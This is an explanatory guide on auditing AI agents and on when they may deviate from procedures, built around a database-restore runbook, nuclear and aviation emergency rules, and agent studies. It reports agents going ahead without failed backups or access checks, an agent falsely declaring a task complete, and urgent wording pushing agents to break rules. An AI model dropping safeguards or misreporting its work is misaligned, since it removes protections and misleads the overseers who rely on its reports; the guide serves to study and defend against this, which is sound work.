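Without the second sample, the auditor would have reported 72. The estimate of 28 missed violations is rough, since finding three in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from about 6 to 78 among the 920. Reading more unflagged runs would narrow the range.

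Reviewers need checking as well. In Copenhagen, the three observers first rated five operations separately and discussed every disagreement. Two people then rated most of the other operations together. Reviewers of traces can do the same, preferably before they see the grader's verdict.

### Auditing a model against its developer's specification

An auditor can apply the same method to the documents developers write about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Anyone with access to a model can take a statement from its developer's document, write requests that the statement applies to, and check whether the model follows it.

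Some statements translate into rules that can be checked against a trace. From the Model Spec's example of the tampered company wiki, we get the rule that the agent must not switch off two-factor authentication before the user has confirmed it, which has the same form as the rule for the restore. The experiments by Laddha and colleagues on conflicting instructions in effect audited another provision, the order of priority.

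Much of a specification concerns honesty, tone and judgement, so the audit will depend heavily on graders. Specifications also change, so the auditor has to judge a reply by the version in force when the model was released. A developer or user can override many of the defaults, so a reply that looks like a breach may be following a system prompt that the auditor can't see. Testing through the API with a known system prompt mostly avoids this problem, though the vendor may still add hidden text.

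If careful reviewers can't agree whether a reply complies, the statement is probably too vague to audit. The auditor should report this vagueness separately from the model's failures, because the remedy is to rewrite the statement.

### What an auditor should ask for

For the restore procedure, the requests might be:

| Ask for | What to check |
|---|---|
| The version record of each run | The auditor is judging the run by the text that the agent had |
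| The complete traces, with tool results | The harness wrote them, and the agent has no means of editing them |
| The database system's own log of restores | Every restore in the log has a trace. One without a trace happened outside the procedure |
| All exceptions | Each one names the step, the reason and the person who allowed it |
| The rules and the human checks on the grader | Each rule has caught a trace that should fail, and people have read some unflagged runs |
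| The response to the last audit | Each finding led to an edit, a new limit or a recorded reason for changing nothing |

A team that restores two databases a year doesn't need a grader or sampling, since someone can read both traces in full. Rules and graders are worth setting up for work that agents do hundreds of times a week.

The exceptions are worth reading closely, and they need more detail than most of the nurses' barcode overrides had. "Snapshot skipped: disk full" is more useful than "snapshot skipped" because someone who knows the reason can add disk space or write another line in step 3. Whether the agent should have continued without the snapshot is a separate question about when it may deviate from the procedure.

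Teams most easily neglect the last row of the table. In Graz, the auditors sent 36 reports to the heads of the departments they had observed and received five replies. Compliance improved between the two years, but the improvement could have been due to chance. BP's managers at Texas City likewise kept certifying their startup procedure after an audit had found outdated procedures.

Suppose one of last year's two restores went ahead without the row-count comparison because the new manifests had no counts. The auditor should be able to find the subsequent edit to step 6 in the version history, along with a test case that the old text fails and the new text passes.

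## When an agent may deviate

Whoever writes a procedure can mark which steps the agent may change and name who can approve other changes. Otherwise, an auditor who reads "Snapshot skipped: disk full" in the record of a restore has to judge afterwards whether the agent should have continued without the snapshot.

### Two views of rules

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposed views. In the first view, managers set rules as fixed and complete limits on what workers may do, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are local and keep changing, workers are the experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to situations too varied to write down.

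The two views lead to different kinds of procedure. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) explains that people who hold the first view mainly try to make procedures accurate and detailed enough to apply directly. People who hold the second expect workers to judge when and how a procedure applies, and write procedures to help them do so.

A single procedure can contain both kinds of rule. *Rules and Procedures* (Provan and Rae, 2019) includes both hard boundaries and "resources for action" among the purposes of procedures. Step 4 of the restore procedure sets a boundary, since nobody may restore without approval. Advice on why row counts might differ would be a resource.

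In a companion paper, Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that draws on both views. The people who follow the rules regularly discuss them with their supervisors and, through the supervisors, with technical and legal experts, who help keep the rules up to date. The paper presents this as a proposal to be tested in the field.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003) that people can cause an accident either by sticking to a procedure after the situation has changed or by adapting it without fully understanding the situation. Others then blame them for being inflexible in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Pressure to comply makes the first failure more likely, and more freedom to adapt makes the second more likely. Dekker advised organisations to study the gap between procedures and practice, and to train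 people to judge when and how to adapt.

### Swissair 111 and the nuclear simulators

One of Dekker's examples is Swissair flight 111, which left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. Less than an hour into the flight, the pilots noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit and soon diverted to Halifax, Canada. They turned away from the airport to lose height and dump fuel, and worked through checklists while a fire spread above the cockpit ceiling. The aircraft hit the sea about 21 minutes after the first smell, killing all 229 people aboard. Dekker, relying on press reports, wrote that the co-pilot had suggested ways to land sooner but the captain had kept to the procedure.

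The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that even if the pilots had diverted to Halifax at the first smell, the fire would have made a safe landing impossible before they could reach the runway. The accident is therefore not evidence that abandoning the checklist would have worked, although the pilots had no way of knowing at the time that they couldn't land safely.

The investigators still criticised the procedures. Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, about as long as the crew had. The Board recommended that crews who notice smoke from an unknown source should prepare to land quickly. Changing the procedure in this way spares the next crew from having to decide under pressure whether to deviate. A procedure's author can spare an agent the same decision by putting the steps that limit damage before those that look for a cause.

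NUREG/CR-6208 (1994), a study for the American nuclear regulator, gives better evidence that people need judgement even when they have detailed procedures. Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis filmed crews from two nuclear plants during 38 training-simulator runs of two kinds of emergency. In one kind, reactor coolant leaked into a connected system built for lower pressure. In the other, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat from the reactor. The crews had highly prescriptive emergency procedures, but they sometimes had to work out for themselves what was happening and plan a response, because the procedures didn't fully cover the situation.

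The crews used this reasoning alongside their procedures, so the study doesn't support working without procedures. The researchers chose demanding emergencies, so the results can't show how often crews would need to go beyond the procedures in ordinary emergencies.

### How American law permits deviation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once allowed no departure from a plant's licence conditions or its technical specifications, the detailed limits and required actions for running the plant. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that hold emergency cooling water under nitrogen pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. The technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need. When it proposed an exception, the NRC (1982) acknowledged that absolute compliance in an emergency can be "a barrier to effective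 protective action".

The exception is now in section 50.54(x) and (y) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. A plant may take "reasonable action" that departs from its licence if it meets every condition below. The last column applies the same conditions to an engineer who wants to restore a database without a snapshot.

| Condition | What it rules out | In a restore |
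|---|---|---|
| There is an emergency | Breaking a rule because it is inconvenient | The failure is causing serious harm now |
| The action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety | Acting now when there is time to change the rule or get help | Waiting for more disk space would make the harm much worse |
| No compliant action that gives adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent | Ignoring an obvious alternative | No approved storage has room for the snapshot |
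| At least a licensed senior operator approves beforehand | A junior operator deciding alone | Someone who knows why the snapshot matters agrees first |

The third condition doesn't require an exhaustive search. Finding an alternative a week later doesn't make the action unlawful if that alternative wasn't apparent at the time. "Equivalent" refers to the protection a rule provides, which another method may provide just as well.

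The fourth condition partly reflects a comment by Commissioner Victor Gilinsky. He wanted senior operators to make the decision because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the basis and importance of the technical specifications. His reasoning suggests that an approver should both understand the rule and outrank the person asking. The NRC later took a looser view of who could decide in a draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), which said that a more senior manager could make the decision without holding an operator's licence or consulting anyone who did.

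The NRC chose not to require its own staff's approval, partly because requiring it would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to people unqualified to judge the action. It also admitted that its proposal gave little guidance on recognising situations that justify a deviation. It planned to rely on review afterwards and to penalise a plant only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances.

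The review depends on prompt reporting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires a plant to tell the NRC about such a deviation as soon as practical, and within an hour at most. The plant must then report how well its response worked and any plant behaviour its staff don't understand. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate route for less urgent problems. The NRC can agree not to enforce a condition when, for example, complying would force a shutdown with no safety benefit.

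In a newer set of reactor rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* keeps the emergency exception in almost the same words. The main change is that the list of approvers now includes a "generally licensed reactor operator" at some plants.

Pilots have more freedom. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (section 91.3) allows a pilot to deviate from the aviation rules in Part 91 "to the extent required" by an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action. The pilot needs nobody's approval and has to send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) also requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance to notify controllers as soon as possible.

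The difference makes sense, since a pilot can't stop in mid-air and wait for a reply. The phrase "to the extent required" is just as useful in a runbook, because an emergency that justifies restoring without a snapshot doesn't also justify skipping the row counts.

### Rigid and unsafe responses by agents

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that didn't switch methods when its instructions called for it. The agent, running on the fairly weak model Qwen3-32B, had to turn essays into an audiobook. Its skill gave a main method for producing speech and other methods to try if that one failed. The first step failed because a file was missing. The agent continued for several turns without trying the other methods, then declared the task complete without a valid result.

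Lin and colleagues conclude that the model treated the list as a literal script. That explanation fits, but the agent also failed to follow the skill, which included the alternatives. A judge found that the model followed the skill in only 14% of the runs in which it loaded one, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. The first model's average score for following the skill fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. The judge, another Claude model, may have favoured Opus, but the gap is large.

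Xu and Wu's experiment provides a clearer case of following instructions too rigidly, since Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file. A procedure's author can't anticipate every such conflict, but can at least make a fallback list hard to misread. For example, "If the first method fails, try the second. The task is complete only when the audio file exists and plays" gives the agent a condition for moving on and a test for finishing.

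Agents can also adapt by completing the task without a safeguard. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, made tools fail while seven models changed files, uploaded them or queried databases. When the failed tool provided protection, such as a backup, a scan or an access check, agents went ahead without it in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally (16%). When the failures were random, they did so in 9 of 247 runs (4%). Agents completed the requested task in 39 of the 50 runs where they went ahead without protection.

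Telling the agent about the missing protection did not always stop it from planning unprotected actions. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which an agent kept doing so after receiving genuine notice that a check had not passed.

A program called ARGUS lets the agent change its method but not the conditions that must hold before a sensitive action. If the usual backup service fails, the agent can use an ordinary file-copying tool instead, provided that it copies the file before changing it. A copy made afterwards would not preserve the original. ARGUS checks the conditions again just before the action, because a permission may have expired or a file may have changed since the agent made its plan.

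Ma and colleagues compared agents with and without ARGUS, a program that blocks unprotected actions, in 864 runs. Agents took 97 unprotected actions in the 288 runs without ARGUS and none in the other 576. Blocking should produce a result like that if the program's conditions are right and agents can't get round it. More interestingly, some agents did better when ARGUS also helped them find an acceptable alternative, though the benefit varied between models. With this help, DeepSeek Flash completed 22.2 percentage points more tasks safely after a service failure than it did with blocking alone.

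### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to obey developers and users except in specific categories of harmful request. Most steps in a procedure fall outside those categories, so a model has no general permission to skip a step it thinks is pointless. It has more freedom when instructions leave something out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

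Under the October text, autonomous work should also have an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but the release notes list no change to the rules on obeying instructions.

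Askell and Carlsmith rely more on judgement in *Claude's Constitution*, which compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should usually follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the operator doesn't give one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it gets. An instruction to take a snapshot before every restore clearly qualifies, because it has a plausible reason and could do little harm.

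Askell and Carlsmith also discuss what to do when an agent gets stuck, for example because a test fails or someone has to confirm a step. They warn against reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, such as that a safeguard doesn't apply this time. It is better for Claude to report that it can't do the task as specified than to get round the safeguard. Because waiting for people slows the work, they suggest asking a question while continuing with other work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. They consider a pause most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

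The two companies therefore agree on most of what matters for a restore. The agent can choose how to do things that the procedure leaves open, but it shouldn't override a safeguard on its own authority. The agent can't learn from either document whether this team would accept a snapshot on a different disk, so the team has to put that in the procedure.

### How much latitude to give

The main argument for giving agents more latitude is that people who write procedures can't foresee everything. The NRC's licensing process included analysis of many possible accidents, yet the resulting rules prohibited an action that operators needed to take at Three Mile Island. Strong models can also adapt well. In the exam-scheduling task that Cheng and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method when its solver failed, and passed. And an agent that stops whenever something unexpected happens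 will send engineers too many requests.

The arguments for giving agents less latitude are mostly about how they adapt procedures. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may still pursue the goal but drop a safeguard, often without any visible effect on the result. If one copy of an agent adapts a procedure unwisely, other copies are also likely to do so in the same way.

An agent is also a poor judge of whether there is an emergency, because it often has to rely on the wording of a ticket, and urgent wording made agents break more rules in tests by Zhao and colleagues. If a procedure let the agent declare an emergency and skip steps, anyone could trigger the exception by marking a ticket "urgent". A person should make that decision, or the procedure should tie it to something a tool can measure, such as disk errors.

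The cost of asking also matters. Suppose that a change has probability p of being wrong and would then cause a loss of L, and that waiting for an answer costs W. If the engineer would catch the mistake, the agent should ask when

p × L > W

In this invented example, waiting ten minutes for the engineer costs $2,000 in lost orders. Restoring without a snapshot has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the agent should ask. Saving the snapshot on another approved disk also has a 1% chance of going wrong, but the loss would be only $5,000. The expected loss is $50, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should go ahead.

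An agent in the middle of a restore can't estimate these figures reliably, and it may favor ones that let it finish. The author should make the comparison beforehand and put the answer in the procedure.

### Stopping and asking

Unlike a pilot, an agent can usually stop and ask, but stopping is safe only at certain points. If the agent stops before step 5 of the restore procedure, the database stays as it was. If it stops while `restore.sh` is running, it may leave a mixture of old and new data. If it stops halfway through step 7, some users may reach the old database while others reach the restored one. Askell and Carlsmith similarly compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation rather than stop partway through it.

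The agent should raise its doubts before step 5. Once the script has started, the agent should either let it finish or reverse the restore from the snapshot, as the procedure specifies, and then stop before traffic moves. The procedure's author can mark these safe stopping points in the text.

An agent that stops work also needs somewhere to send it. Havinga and colleagues studied a water company for three months and found that maintenance crews often stopped work without treating it as an important safety decision. They usually handed the job to another crew better placed to do it. Procedures sometimes made crews think about stopping but rarely led them to stop, because the next crew would have faced the same requirement.

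An agent that can't fix a full disk needs to reach someone who can add storage or approve an exception, because passing the problem to another copy of itself would not help. It also needs to tell that person what it has already tried, so they don't have to start again.

Google has built a handover of this kind into AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to alerts from the company's live services. According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, the agent repairs minor incidents by itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause or reaches the limit of what it's allowed to do, it calls an engineer and posts the full history of its investigation.

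Google also adjusts how much freedom the agent has as the risk changes. For example, moving traffic away from a group of machines may be low-risk on a quiet day but dangerous at the busiest hour. A separate program checks each action the agent proposes. If the risk has risen, the program sends actions that would normally run automatically to an engineer for approval. Google also requires agents' tools to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's effects without changing anything. Before a restore, a dry run could show the engineer which tables the script would overwrite.

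### Marking each step

A team can build these ideas into a procedure with three marks:

- **Adaptable.** The agent may change this and carry on.
- **Adaptable with a record.** The agent may change this, but it must record what it changed, why, and how it knows that the purpose of the step is still met.
- **Fixed without approval.** The agent must stop until a named person has approved the exact change.

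To choose a mark, the author first asks whether a wrong change could cause harm that is hard to reverse, remove a safeguard, or exceed someone's permission. If so, the mark is "fixed without approval". If not, the author asks whether anyone will later need to know about the change, for example to find a file, repeat the work or correct the procedure. If so, the change needs a record. Everything else is adaptable. If the author hasn't marked a situation, the agent should treat it as fixed.

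Marking whole steps would be too crude, because a step can have a fixed purpose and a flexible method. For the restore procedure, the marks might be:

| Step | Fixed without approval | Adaptable with a record | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the request | The database | The interpretation of a vague time, such as "before last night's release" | Where to look up the release time |
| 2. Check the backup | Every file and checksum must match | None | How to compare them |
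| 3. Take a snapshot | A complete copy of the present state must exist before step 5 | Which approved storage holds the copy | When to retry after a brief network fault |
| 4. Get approval | The engineer's decision | Which channel to use if the usual one is down | The wording, if the request names the database, the backup and the data that the restore will lose |
| 5. Run the script | The script and its inputs | None | None |
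| 6. Compare row counts | Every count must match | None | How to count, if the method only reads data |
| 7. Switch traffic | Traffic moves only after step 6 passes | A short delay to avoid a busy period | None |
| 8. Record the outcome | None | Where to put the record if the ticket system is down | The wording of the explanation |

Marking an entry as fixed doesn't enforce it, so the tools should enforce as many of the fixed entries as possible. The records are useful only if someone reads them. If agents have stored the snapshot somewhere else in three out of four restores, the owner should change the default location or buy a larger disk. Hale and Borys recommend this kind of continual adjustment.

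### When the snapshot fails

Suppose that the orders database has lost a table, and the snapshot in step 3 fails because the disk is full. The snapshot needs 300 gigabytes and the disk has 40 free. Under the marks above, the agent should:

1. Check whether the failed attempt left a partial file. The agent may delete that file, because this run created it, and should record having done so.
2. Look for other approved storage with enough room. If there is some, take the snapshot there, verify it, record the new location and go on to step 4. The approval request should mention the change.
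3. If there is none, stop and page the on-call engineer, giving the space needed, the space available and the places already checked.
4. If the engineer doesn't answer within fifteen minutes, page the second contact, and leave the database as it is until someone replies.

The fourth item fills the gap that the test cases exposed.

Several quick solutions are not allowed. The agent must not delete older snapshots to make room, because one of them may be the only way to undo somebody else's mistake. It must not copy the data to storage outside the approved list, because customer records could end up somewhere with weaker protection. It must not take a snapshot of only part of the database unless the engineer agrees that the part is enough.

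The engineer could approve a restore without a snapshot, but the conditions in the nuclear rule suggest that this should be rare. If the database is damaged but stable, and more storage will be ready in twenty minutes, the restore should wait because there is an adequate alternative. If the disk is failing and the engineer expects to lose more data every minute, the exception may be reasonable. All the other steps would still apply. The engineer should tell the procedure's owner within an hour, which is the limit for a nuclear plant and easy to meet with a short message.

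To allow for this exception, the restore tool should accept either a verified snapshot or a waiver from the approval system that names the database, the backup and the missing snapshot. If the tool accepts only a snapshot, an engineer in an emergency may switch off the whole check. The auditor's rule on the order of steps needs the same alternative, or the auditor will report an approved exception as a violation.

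Step 3 might then read:

```markdown
3. Take a snapshot of the present state.
   - Fixed without approval: a complete, verified copy must
     exist before step 5. Delete nothing that this run did
     not create.
   - Adaptable with a record: the location, if it is on the
     approved storage list.
   - Adaptable: when to retry after a brief network fault.
   - Stop if: no approved location has room. Leave the database
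     as it is and page the on-call engineer. After 15 minutes
     without an answer, page the second contact.
```

The author could also prevent most of these cases by adding a check for free space to step 1. The agent would then report a full disk at the start of the restore, and the engineer could add storage while the agent checked the backup.
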